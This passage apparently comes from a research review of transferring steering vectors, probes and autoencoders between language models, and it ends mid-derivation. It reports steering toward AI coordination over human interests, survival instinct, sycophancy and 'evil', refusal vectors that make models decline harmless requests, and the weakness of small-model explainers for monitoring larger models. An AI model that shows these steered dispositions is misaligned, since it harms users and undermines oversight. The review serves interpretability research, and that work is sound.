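Chen and colleagues show most clearly what transfers and what doesn't. They fitted maps in both directions for three pairs of models: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They call the maps stitches because one can run the first layers of one model, map the hidden state into the other model, and finish the computation there.

The error in predicting the next token (the cross-entropy loss) is 2.52 for Gemma 2 2B and 2.36 for Gemma 2 9B. It rises to 3.28 when a run starts in the small model and finishes in the large one. With GPT-2, the combined run does about as well as the small model alone. The map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B therefore loses much of the information that the larger model's later layers use. Steering is less demanding because the map only has to preserve one direction.

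To test this, they made a vector for each of twenty European languages by taking the mean difference in activations between sentences in that language and parallel English sentences from the European Parliament. They then gave the steered model 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language and counted the answers in the target language. The table shows the percentages for ten of the languages.

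| Language | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, native vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Italian | 7 | 56 | 69 | 60 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Danish | 65 | 14 | 42 | 25 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Hungarian | 2 | 1 | 72 | 6 |
| Latvian | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

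In the 9B model, the vectors from the 2B model worked more than half the time for German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch. They sometimes worked for Swedish and Danish. For each of the other twelve languages, they worked at most 4% of the time.

The low native scores for French and Italian probably don't reflect the 9B model's abilities. Its native vectors scored below 10% for nine languages, exactly those whose two-letter codes run alphabetically from "fr" (French) to "ro" (Romanian). In the 2B model, native vectors for the same nine languages scored between 23% and 83%. A technical fault in one batch of runs therefore seems more likely than a cause in the languages themselves. In the other eleven languages, native vectors in the 9B model succeeded 54% of the time on average, and transferred vectors 18%.

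Greek is the most informative failure. Both models write Greek more than 80% of the time when steered with their native vectors, so both have a suitable direction, but the map fails to convert one into the other. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages, and found that the languages most frequent in it tended to transfer best. A map fitted on almost no Greek has little information about how either model represents it, so the failure may be due to the text rather than to any difference between the models. Refitting the map on multilingual text would test this.

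They had less success transferring vectors for format instructions between the instruct versions of the same models. No transferred vector beat the native one, and transfer from small to large was generally weak. They suspect the same kind of gap in the data. These vectors come from the last token of a prompt, just after the special tokens that mark chat turns, which don't occur in ordinary web text. Some of the instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, so their vectors were noisy before the transfer.

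### Autoencoders, probes and kinds of feature

Chen and colleagues also transferred whole sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder has one set of directions for detecting features and another for writing them back, so the first set transfers like probes and the second like steering vectors. For Gemma, the autoencoder left 21% of the variance unexplained in the 2B model and 42% after transfer to the 9B model. For Pythia, the figure rose from 17% to 52%. Part of the loss is unavoidable because the transferred features can't span more dimensions than the smaller model has.

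The transferred autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for training. For Pythia 160M, training from it reached about 90% of variance explained with 30 to 50% less computation than training from random weights, and fitting the map added only about 1%. But training a small autoencoder only to transfer it would use more computation than it saved. The small model's autoencoder took $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations to train, and even a 50% saving on the $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ needed for the larger one is only $6 \times 10^{16}$.

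Probes transferred more easily. On average across eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the hidden states of Pythia 70M was about as accurate on Pythia 160M as a probe trained on Pythia 160M itself. Probes built from a few autoencoder features also worked on most tasks without retraining, but they did badly at recognising programming languages and human languages.

To find out which features transfer best, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the grammar but change the content, so a list of fruit might become a list of pets. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and semantic if it was active on only some. Then they measured how closely each feature's contribution to the next-token prediction in the larger model followed its contribution in the smaller one.

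Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings, which smaller models lack. Rare topics could also produce this pattern, because, as suggested for Greek, a map fitted on few examples of a topic will be poor for that topic.

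A few features with known functions kept those functions in the larger model. Two features in GPT-2 small have large weights but lie mostly in directions that have little effect on the final read-out, a pattern typical of features that regulate the model's confidence. They had the same properties in GPT-2 medium. Another feature makes an attention head attend more to the first token of the text, which in effect switches the head off. It did this in the larger model too, though Chen and colleagues also saw it have the opposite effect there.

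### From 1.7 billion parameters to 235 billion

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested by far the largest size gap. Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and often interrupt it to check themselves, in paragraphs that begin with "Wait" or "But". Vitenko looked for a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model continue reasoning without these interruptions.

He used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes a hidden state in words and the other rebuilds it from the description. He took 35 points in one solution at which the model was about to start a check. In each description, he replaced the prediction of what comes next with a prediction that the derivation continues. He then rebuilt the hidden states from the original and edited descriptions and averaged the difference over the 35 points to get the steering vector. He added this vector at paragraph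 breaks while the model was reasoning.

To transfer the vector to larger models, he fitted ridge maps on about 46,700 pairs of hidden states per model, taken from layers about 70% of the way through. The first two columns show results for 400 questions from MATH, a standard set of competition-style problems, and the last two are for 128 harder problems from actual competitions. Strength is again relative to the hidden state's length.

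| Model | Strength | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Tokens saved, harder problems | Accuracy change, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 points | 14.1% | −7.0 points |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The savings on MATH are so similar partly because Vitenko chose the strength whose saving was closest to that of the 1.7B model, among those that lowered accuracy on practice questions by at most one point. But there might have been no suitable strength, and tuning alone can't explain the savings, because random directions sent through the same maps made the output 4 to 7% longer.

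The transferred vector even did better than a native mean difference between moments of checking and moments of carrying on, which saved 26.7% in the 8B model and 25.9% in the 30B model. This is better evidence for Vitenko's way of making the vector than for the transfer, because the vector also beats the mean difference in the 1.7B model. It is fairer to compare two mean differences. In the 8B model, the mean difference transferred from the 1.7B model saved 22.0%, about four fifths of what the native one saved.

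The larger models answer 98 to 99% of the MATH questions correctly without steering, so harm from steering is hard to detect on those questions. On the harder competition problems, steering lowered every model's accuracy, presumably because some of the checks were needed. The 1.7B model lost the most accuracy, so the drop seems to come from the vector itself and not from the transfer.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) transferred a direction meant to improve reasoning from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-14B. They subtracted the hidden states of the base 4B model from those of its post-trained version, and mapped the difference to the base 14B model. The base 14B model's score on AGIEval Math, a set of exam questions, rose from 61.1% to 71.3%. The post-trained 14B model scored 67.8%.

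They fitted the map on the same questions that they used to find the direction. This is less of a problem here than with an ordinary mean difference, because the fit used only the two base models and nothing from the post-trained 14B model. They used separate practice questions to choose the strength and the number of dimensions the map keeps. They also moved a direction for step-by-step reasoning from Qwen1.5-14B to Qwen1.5-7B, which raised accuracy on MATH from 8.0% to 20.1%. Overall, they report larger relative gains from small to large than from large to small. In the language experiments, by contrast, vectors kept more of their effect when moved from large to small.

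### Reading a larger model through a small one's explainer

Vitenko also tried to reuse the explainer, since training one is expensive. He mapped a hidden state from the larger model into the 1.7B model's space, had the explainer describe it, rebuilt a hidden state from the description, and mapped that back into the larger model's space. If the description captured everything, the result would match the original.

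In the 1.7B model itself, the rebuilt states explained 63.2% of the variance. Through the maps, they explained 33.4% for the 8B model and 38.6% for the 30B model. He did not try the 235B model. Most of the loss came from describing the states in text. When he mapped the states down and straight back up without describing them, they explained 58.4% for the 8B model and 68.6% for the 30B model.

Another comparison suggests that even these scores overstate what the explainer picks up from the larger model. Vitenko had the explainer describe the 1.7B model's hidden state on the same text, then mapped the rebuilt state up to each larger model. This explained 31.8% for the 8B model and 37.4% for the 30B model, almost as much as before. The descriptions seem to be mostly about the text, which both models were given, and to contain little that is specific to the larger model.

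A direct test supports this. At about 960 paragraph breaks for each larger model, Vitenko compared how likely that model and the 1.7B model were to start a check next. The differences in likelihood correlated positively but weakly, at 0.07 to 0.19, with differences in the descriptions of the models' hidden states. The mapped hidden states themselves gave a higher correlation than the descriptions for the 8B model, at 0.38, and a slightly higher one for the 30B model, at 0.17. These results are discouraging for monitoring a large model with a small model's tools, even though the steering vector transferred between the same models without much trouble.

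### What the successes have in common

The Gemma and Qwen vectors described above were each transferred within one family, though Balasubramanian and colleagues also report preliminary gains across families. A shared tokenizer let the experimenters pair hidden states token by token, and similar training data gave the models similar things to represent. Google also trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B to imitate a larger model's predictions, and Alibaba did much the same with its smaller Qwen3 models. Models trained this way may resemble each other more than models trained separately on the same text.

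The choice of layer seems to matter less. Bello and colleagues aim for layers at a similar relative depth, but they use layer 20 in both Gemma 2 models, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model's 26 layers and less than halfway through the 9B model's 42. The vectors still worked. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, Vitenko found that layers 22 to 30 gave similar results and that only layer 18 was too weak.

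*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. The researchers learned which layers correspond for 42 pairings of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and found that each target layer draws on a band of neighbouring source layers. Pairing single layers by relative depth was less accurate, but it came closer to the learned map within a family than between families.

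The direction can come from the small model, but its strength is harder to get right, and so far all of these experimenters have used the target model to set it. Chen and colleagues ran text in the desired language through the target model. Vitenko tuned the strength on practice questions and settled on a push twice as large for the 235B model as for the 30B model. The margin for error was small. On the competition problems, a strength of 1.5 worked in the 235B model, but at a strength of 2 the model hit the length limit in 39% of its attempts.

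Most of the gaps in size are modest. The number of parameters grows between two and five times from Pythia 70M to 160M, Gemma 2 2B to 9B, Qwen3-4B to 14B and Qwen3-1.7B to 8B. Only Vitenko tested larger gaps, of 18 and 138 times. The two largest Qwen3 models use only some of their parameters for each token, about 3 billion out of 30 billion and 22 billion out of 235 billion, so these figures somewhat overstate the gap. Counting only the parameters used for each token, the largest gap is 13 times, and the evidence for it comes from one vector and one kind of task.

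Bello and colleagues asked whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. The target's large size no longer looks like the main obstacle, but the source may be too small. In the experiments by Bello and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Vitenko, the smallest source model that yielded a working steering vector had 1.7 billion parameters. A much smaller model may not have a clear enough direction to transfer.

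## Does transfer work between models from different developers?

Steering vectors transfer between models from different developers, but usually with some loss. In the largest test, which covered 11 models from five families, maps fitted on ordinary questions kept about half of a vector's effect on average. The reports of nearly perfect transfer come from studies that fitted the map on examples of the concept itself. Such a map can reproduce the target model's native vector even if the two models have nothing in common.

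Transfer may be harder between model families than within one, because developers use different tokenizers, training data and training procedures. A forum post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, compared models of 1 to 3 billion parameters using a bias-corrected form of CKA, a score of how similarly two networks arrange the same items. Between families, the highest score for any pair of layers was about 0.22, while two Llama models reached 0.91. The Llama figure somewhat overstates the similarity to expect within a family, because Meta made both models by pruning a larger Llama, so they did not start from unrelated random weights.

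### Eleven concepts in three models

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran an early test with many concepts in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They used the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and of Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, and moved vectors between every pair in both directions. Seven of their eleven concepts come from the multiple-choice questions of Panickssery and colleagues, and for these the steering vector is a mean difference. For the other four (harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear), it is the first principal component of the differences between paired examples.

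Huang and colleagues fitted the map by least squares on last-token hidden states, with no penalty or offset. In the main experiment, they fitted a separate map for each concept, on the same examples that define the concept's vector. In a second experiment, they moved each vector with a map fitted on a different concept's examples. As a control, they also tried a matrix of random numbers.

The table shows some of the results for vectors transferred from Qwen2 to the two Llama models. Each figure is the average probability, in percent, that the model gives to the answer letter matching the concept. "AI coordination" means putting cooperation with other AI systems ahead of human interests, and "myopic reward" means preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

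| Target and concept | No steering | Native vector | Transferred, concept's own map | Transferred, another concept's map | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, AI coordination | 30.1 | 75.2 | 73.1 | 79.0 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2, corrigibility | 63.8 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 73.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama 2, survival instinct | 33.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1, AI coordination | 20.1 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 34.3 | 50.3 |
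| Llama 3.1, corrigibility | 81.6 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1, myopic reward | 61.9 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 87.8 | 50.8 |

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rate how strongly open-ended answers expressed each concept. Across all concepts and measures, they report that transfer failed to move the model toward the concept in only 4 of 216 cases with the concept's own map, and in 17 of 216 with another concept's map. But that total appears to include the entries for unsteered and natively steered models, and only 108 entries are transfers. Of these, 10 are worse than the unsteered model with the concept's own map, and 22 with another concept's map. Both counts are still far below the 54 expected from vectors with no effect.

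### Why a perfect score proves little

The vector transferred with the concept's own map probably matches the native vector closely because, as described earlier, a map fitted on only a few of a concept's own examples can return the native vector by construction. The match may therefore not be strong evidence that the models share a representation.

Suppose a source model has three dimensions and a concept has only two examples. The source's hidden state is $(1,0,0)$ for the text with the concept and $(0,1,0)$ for the text without it. The target's hidden states for the same texts are $(5,-2)$ and $(1,1)$. Least squares will find a matrix that maps each source state to the corresponding target state with zero error. That matrix also maps the source's difference, $(1,-1,0)$, to the target's own difference, $(4,-3)$. The two differences would match in this way even if the target's hidden states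 were random.

The same happens with more examples, as long as their hidden states in the source model are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples.

The data in this study easily meet the first condition. Each concept has between 128 and 1,000 items, so even if every item supplies two hidden states, one for each answer, there are at most 2,000 hidden states per concept. That is well below the models' widths, which are 3,584 for Qwen2 7B and 4,096 for the two Llama models. Near-duplicate examples and rounding could keep the fit from being exact, but it should be very close.

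The results fit this argument. Across the 42 transfers for the seven multiple-choice concepts, the probability after steering with the transferred vector differs from the result with the target's native vector by a median of 0.2 percentage points and at most 2.1. In all 10 transfers that did worse than no steering, the native vector also did worse than no steering.

Huang and colleagues report that transferred vectors outperformed native ones in 31 of 42 cases for these concepts. They seem to have counted a case as a win for transfer whenever a vector from either of the two source models outperformed the native one. If all three vectors were equally good, the native one would come first by chance a third of the time, so transfer would win about 28 of the 42 cases.

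The argument is a little weaker for the other four concepts. A principal component, like a mean difference, is a weighted sum of the differences between examples, but its weights depend on the source model. The map returns the same weighted sum of the target's differences, which may not be the target's own principal component. The result is still built entirely from the target's hidden states on examples of the concept, so its steering effect on the target is unsurprising.

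This also affects the test of a small source model. Huang and colleagues found that a harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B had only a moderate effect in that model but a much stronger one in Qwen2 7B, about the same as vectors from the larger models. They conclude that vectors from weak models can control strong ones. But the small model's width is 896 and the harmfulness set has only 128 items, so the map could again fit the examples exactly, and nearly all of the direction may have come from Qwen2 7B.

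### When a random map beats the native vector

On AI coordination in Llama 3.1, the native vector raises the probability of the matching answer from 20% to 32%, while a random map raises it to 50 or 51%, depending on the source model. The gap is larger in Qwen2, where the probability is 11% with the native vector and 49 or 51% with a random map.

The random map's apparent gains come from disrupting the model, not from finding a better direction. Each question has two possible answers, and the letter that matches the concept varies. A model too disrupted to process the question splits its probability about evenly between the answers, so its score moves toward 50%. This counts as a success if the unsteered model scored 20% and as a failure if it scored 80%. Huang and colleagues notice that the random maps score around 50% and attribute the apparent gains to chance, but the same effect could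 also inflate the other vectors' scores.

The random maps are also a poor control because they make the steering vectors much too long. The size that Huang and colleagues report for these matrices suggests that the entries have a variance of about one. Such a matrix makes a vector about 60 times longer, and they added the result without rescaling it. The comparison shows that adding a huge vector in an arbitrary direction breaks the model, but it provides little evidence about whether a vector of the right length in an arbitrary direction would have worked.

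The probabilities are still useful evidence when a score changes in a way that disruption can't easily cause, either away from 50% or from below 50% to well above it. With another concept's map, the score moved toward the concept in one of these ways in 30 of 42 transfers. In 8 it rose toward 50% without reaching it, and in 4 it fell. The rise from 30% to 79% on AI coordination in Llama 2 is therefore good evidence of transfer, unlike the rise from 20% to 34% in Llama 3.1.

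### What another concept's map can carry

Using another concept's map also avoids the exact-fit problem, since that map was not trained on the examples that define the vector. Where the native vector raised the probability by at least 10 points, the transferred vector typically produced about three quarters of that gain, though individual results ranged from slightly negative to more than the native gain.

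The results were less encouraging for open-ended answers, where GPT-4o mini rated 16 of the 42 transfers below the unsteered model, not much better than the 21 expected by chance. Some of the gains were large, however. For myopic reward, Llama 3.1's rating rose from 3.6 out of 10 to 5.1 with the vector from Llama 2 and to 6.1 with the one from Qwen2, compared with 7.0 with its native vector. The transferred harmfulness vector did about as well as the native vector in one of the six directions and lost more than a third of its effect in the other five.

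All seven multiple-choice concepts use the same format, with the hidden state taken at an answer letter, so the text used to fit a map on one concept closely resembles the text for the others. This makes the test less demanding than it would be if the maps were fitted on ordinary prose.

The distances Huang and colleagues report don't support their suggestion that a map works for other concepts because the maps are numerically similar. For maps from Llama 2 to Qwen2, they measure the distance between two matrices as the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. It is 574 between the maps of two concepts and 3,855 between a learned map and a random matrix. But a random matrix of this size with unit-variance entries has a length of about 3,832, which accounts for nearly all of the larger distance. The squared distance between unrelated matrices is roughly the sum of their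 squared lengths, so the learned maps have a length of only about 430. Two unrelated matrices of that length would be about 600 apart, hardly more than 574.

That makes sense if each map fits its own few examples and sends everything perpendicular to them to zero. Two such maps can differ almost everywhere and still agree on the few directions that all the multiple-choice questions share. In that case, the successful transfers are evidence that the models correspond along those directions, not that one matrix can translate everything.

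### Maps fitted on ordinary questions

The strongest evidence on transfer between families comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They used 11 instruct models with 1 to 72 billion parameters: three each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, plus Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B. They fitted a ridge map for each of the 110 ordered pairs of models, using 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains.

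Their main steering vector, for refusal, is the mean difference in activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding it makes a model decline harmless requests. In each target, they applied every vector at the smallest strength at which the native vector made the model refuse at least half of a set of harmless prompts. They then reported how much of the native vector's effect the transferred one recovered. They left out Mistral as a target because it rarely refuses anything, which leaves 100 pairs.

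The average recovery was 54%, with a 95% interval of 37 to 70%. Random directions, and random source directions sent through the same map, recovered at most 1%. The average includes 18 pairs of models from the same family, but even if all 18 had recovered 100%, the other 82 pairs would still average 44%. Exact fitting can't explain this result, because the map had not been fitted on the harmful and harmless instructions. Disruption can't explain it either, because the random controls recovered almost nothing.

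Recovery depended on the text used to fit the map. Maps fitted only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, recovered 2%. When Armstrong and colleagues added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions, recovery rose to 102% and was the same within model families as across them. Vectors from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, worked as well in Llama 3.1 70B as that model's own vectors.

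Armstrong and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models share a mechanism for refusal, which the map can capture once its training data cover the right region. The objection raised against Huang and colleagues also applies to this result. The extra prompts give the map the difference between the target's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, and a native refusal vector is just that difference. Armstrong and colleagues found that a native vector computed from the same 32 prompts recovers 97%, and they acknowledge that transfer therefore saves no labelling here.

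Shuffling the extra pairs separately within the harmful and harmless prompts would help decide between the two explanations. If recovery stayed near 100%, the map would need only information about which prompts were harmful. Until someone runs this control, the 54% is better evidence of how closely the models already correspond.

### How much of a vector the data cover

Armstrong and colleagues also explain why the choice of text matters so much. Ridge regression shrinks the directions along which the source's hidden states vary little in the fitting data. They measure how much of a vector $d$ survives the shrinking with a coverage score,

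$$c = \frac{\left\| (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^\top X\, d \right\|}{\|d\|},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the source's hidden states with their average subtracted, and $\alpha$ is the ridge penalty. The score is 1 if the data cover the vector fully and 0 if the hidden states never vary along it. In the earlier example of a vector split equally between two directions, of which ridge keeps 99% and 50%, the score is 0.78.

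They prove that, if the target's hidden states are a linear function of the source's plus random noise, the angle $\theta$ between the expected transferred vector and the expected native one satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the two models. It is large if the true relation between them stretches other directions much more than it stretches $d$, which amplifies small errors in those directions. For the refusal vector, the ordinary questions give an average coverage of 0.88, so the angle could be up to 28 degrees even with $\kappa=1$. Adding the full set of harmful and harmless prompts raises coverage to 0.995 and lowers this limit to about 6 degrees.

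The experiments show a fairly sharp coverage threshold. Refusal vectors with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the native effect on average, and those with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%. Researchers can compute coverage from the source model alone, so they can identify vectors that are likely to fail with little computation, before trying to steer the target. Low coverage could also explain why the Greek vector failed to transfer between the two Gemma models when the map was trained mostly on English text.

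However, the coverage score doesn't measure how well two models correspond. High coverage is necessary for a reliable transfer but doesn't guarantee one. The proof assumes a linear relation that holds for both the concept's prompts and the fitting data, and a transfer experiment is partly meant to test whether such a relation exists. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, coverage had almost no correlation with recovery across pairs of models.

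Poor coverage also makes the map's predictions worse in general. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map on one of the nine domains, it explained 48% of the variance in the target's hidden states on new questions from that domain. On the other eight domains, it did much worse than always guessing the average. A single map fitted on all nine domains did about as well overall as the nine single-domain maps did on their own domains. These failures come from using a map on domains it wasn't fitted on, so they are not evidence that models from different developers are incompatible.

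Another proposed test that needs no labels helps choose between several source models. It replaces the target's hidden states on ordinary questions with mapped states from each source and measures how much the target's next-token predictions change. Choosing the source that changes them least raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, while the best choice in hindsight would have given 80%.

Transferred directions do not always have specific effects. Armstrong and colleagues describe an experiment in which Syed (2026) used ridge regression to map a direction for misaligned behaviour between four model families. The mapped direction changed the target model's behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Sadeghi and Becker, who fitted their maps on neutral text, found that steering transferred unevenly across families.

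### What a win rate leaves out

Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Pinto's *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports its win rates as 71.0% for transferred vectors, 68.0% for native ones and 65.7% for the baseline, with a p-value of 0.14. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so Agarwal's study does not establish a difference.

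The bigger problem is that the native vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, so there was hardly any effect to transfer. Dividing the transferred gain of 5.3 points by the native gain would give a recovery of 230%, but this doesn't show that transfer made the vectors more than twice as good.

Pinto objects that a win rate measures how often one output beats another, not the size of the effect. Suppose four unsteered answers each score 3 out of 10 for a concept. A vector that raises every score to 3.1 has a win rate of 100%. Another vector that raises three of the scores to 8 and lowers the fourth to 2.9 has a win rate of only 75%, though its effect is far larger. Two vectors with similar win rates may therefore steer a model to very different degrees.

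Testing at a single steering strength adds to the uncertainty. Pinto studied a different kind of transfer, from ordinary chat to work as an agent with tools within the same model. He divided the vector's effect in the agent setting by its effect in chat, at several strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, and in one Qwen2.5 7B experiment from 10.05 to 0.84. In all five cases that he could score, the vector looked stronger in the agent setting at some strengths and weaker at others.

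Comparing two models at a single steering strength can mislead if one needs a higher strength than the other before its behaviour changes. At a low strength, the less sensitive model seems not to respond, while at a high strength, both may reach the maximum effect and look equally steerable. Measuring the effect over a range of strengths would distinguish a vector that needs a higher strength from one that can't produce the behaviour at all.

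According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal also reports that transfer between architectures works for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse in smaller ones. Armstrong and colleagues found no such limit. Recovery was 97% and 102% in their two smallest targets, which have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. But they fitted those maps with harmful and harmless prompts, so much of the direction may have come from the target itself, and it is still unclear whether there is a minimum size.

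### Shared landmarks instead of a fitted map

Another way to connect models is to describe every direction by its relation to a fixed set of texts. For these texts, which they call anchors, Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use 300 prompts from public benchmarks. For each model, they subtract the average hidden state from each anchor's hidden state and rescale the result to length one. A steering vector then becomes a list of 300 cosines, one per anchor, and these lists can be compared between models of any width.

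The method averages the lists from several source models, then builds a vector for a new model by summing that model's 300 anchor states, each weighted by its entry in the averaged list. With one source model, this is the same as multiplying the vector by $Y^\top X$, where $X$ and $Y$ hold the anchor states of the source and new models. The method therefore behaves like a heavily penalised ridge map, which needs little data but favours directions along which the anchors vary most.

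Kim and Han compared vectors for ten concepts, including refusal, sentiment and sycophancy, across five model families. The lists for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.79 between Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but 0.19 between Gemma and those four, where some concepts pointed in opposite directions. In steering tests, the reconstructed vectors raised the refusal rate by up to 46 percentage points.

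The 0.79 similarity between families is probably somewhat too high, because Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise it. Choosing layers this way also requires a native vector for each model, so the method as tested still needs some labelled examples from the target model.

Armstrong and colleagues steered three Gemma models successfully with vectors from other families, so Gemma's poor result does not necessarily mean that its concepts are different. The result may be poor because a few directions with very large variation dominate the cosines in Gemma. A regression can rescale those directions, but the anchor method cannot.

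### A dictionary of features for both models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It takes the hidden states that both models produce for the same text, encodes them as one list of features, and reconstructs each model's hidden state from that list. Each shared feature therefore pairs a direction in one model with the corresponding direction in the other.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of hidden states from the middle layers. Because the models tokenize text differently, they widened the stretch of text in each model until the two stretches matched. Of the crosscoder's 131,072 features, at most about 200 are active on a typical token. They reserved 5% of the features for each model alone.

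They translate a steering vector in three steps:

1. Find the shared features whose directions in the source model have the highest cosine with the steering vector.
2. Look up the directions of the same features in the target model.
3. Average those directions, giving each a weight equal to its cosine from the first step.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested transfer on three vectors found in Llama without the crosscoder, for "evil", hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour. The crosscoder feature most similar to each vector had a cosine similarity of 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination, so none of the three was already in the crosscoder's dictionary. With the translated sycophancy vector, Qwen flattered the user much as Llama did with the original.

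This shows that the method can work, but the evidence is mainly example answers. Without a comparison to a native Qwen vector or a random selection of features, we can't tell how much of the effect was lost. The averaging also gives too much weight to directions that several features nearly share, because each of those features adds to the average. Unlike a linear map, the method ignores any part of the steering vector that the selected features don't cover.

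The crosscoder is mainly meant to find features that two models don't share, which is useful for understanding failed transfers. Among the features reserved for one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken found one in Qwen related to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama related to American exceptionalism. Steering each model with its own feature made its answers more favourable to the corresponding view.

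To check whether such features belong to only one model, they used a separately fitted linear map to transfer the features' directions to the other model. They then steered both models and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. Many of the features reserved for one model received the lowest similarity rating, while shared features usually did better. A low rating could mean that the other model lacks the concept, or only that the map was inaccurate for that kind of text. Refitting the map on text about the concept would help distinguish these explanations, but it might also create the match the map is supposed to detect.

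### Linking many layers to many layers

All the methods so far pair one source layer with one target layer, at one depth or several. This may be too rigid for models from different developers, which can have different numbers of layers and build up the same information at different depths. Sudakov and colleagues let each target layer draw on all source layers at once. Their learned layer maps also helped explain why transfer within a family works with different choices of layer.

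For a given text, let $h_j$ be the source's hidden state at layer $j$. The method first forms a weighted average for each target layer $l$,

$$\tilde h_l = \sum_j w_{lj}\, h_j , \qquad \sum_j w_{lj} = 1 ,$$

and then converts $\tilde h_l$ to the target's coordinates with a matrix and a small neural network, which are the same for all layers. The weights come from an attention mechanism like the one inside a transformer, so they can change from text to text. Sudakov and colleagues trained everything together on about a thousand conversations for each pair of models.

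For models of similar size, the mapped hidden state was closer to the target model's true state for the same prompt than to its state for any other test prompt 83% of the time. A version that paired layers by relative depth reached 73%. The learned map did much worse when each target layer could use only one source layer, and it also did worse when its weights were the same for all texts.

The learned map's advantage over fixed pairing was largest when the two models came from different families. Pairs that included Gemma gave the weakest results, as they did with anchors. The learned map also transferred steering better than the simpler methods in all three of the paper's tests.

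Because the map is nonlinear, the experimenter has to compute the change to the target model's hidden states separately for each prompt. This means mapping those states into the source model's space, adding the source's steering vector, and mapping the resulting change back, which requires maps in both directions.

The weights cover broad bands of source layers, perhaps partly because neighbouring layers hold very similar hidden states, so several combinations of them can predict the target almost equally well. The bands therefore don't necessarily mean that the models spread the same computation over different layers. The better steering results may also be partly due to the map's greater flexibility.

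## Can a map be fitted from words instead of recorded activations?

A map can be fitted from words, at least between language models. Two models that share a word each have a vector for it, and a few thousand shared words provide enough pairs to fit a map. In the largest test, a rotation fitted on 6,000 words transferred the steering vectors of other words between model families, and the transferred vectors had side effects similar to those of the target model's own vectors. Pairing words also avoids having to align the two models' tokens, and the simplest version doesn't require running either model.

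The word vectors come from a language model's last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the final hidden state and the token's output vector, which is part of the model's weights. Adding the output vector for "dog" to the final hidden state raises the scores of "dog" and of words with similar vectors.

According to Murphy and Brostow, the idea of matching word vectors comes from machine translation. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues linked the word vectors of two languages with a linear map, and in 2015 Xing and colleagues restricted such a map to a rotation.

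### LM-Steer

*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses shared words to transfer a form of steering between models. Its method, LM-Steer, changes the output vectors instead of the hidden states. It replaces each word's output vector $e_v$ with $e_v + \epsilon W e_v$, where $W$ is a square matrix trained on examples of a style and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. If $c$ is the final hidden state, this adds $\epsilon\, c^\top W e_v$ to the score of word $v$. This change depends on the context, whereas adding a fixed vector to $c$ would change the word's score by the same amount in every context.

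To transfer $W$, they fit a matrix $H$ that converts the target model's output vectors into the source model's, so that $e_v \approx He'_v$, where the prime marks the target. They assume that $H$ also converts the final hidden states. Then

$$c^\top W e_v \approx (Hc')^\top W (He'_v) = c'^\top (H^\top W H)\, e'_v ,$$

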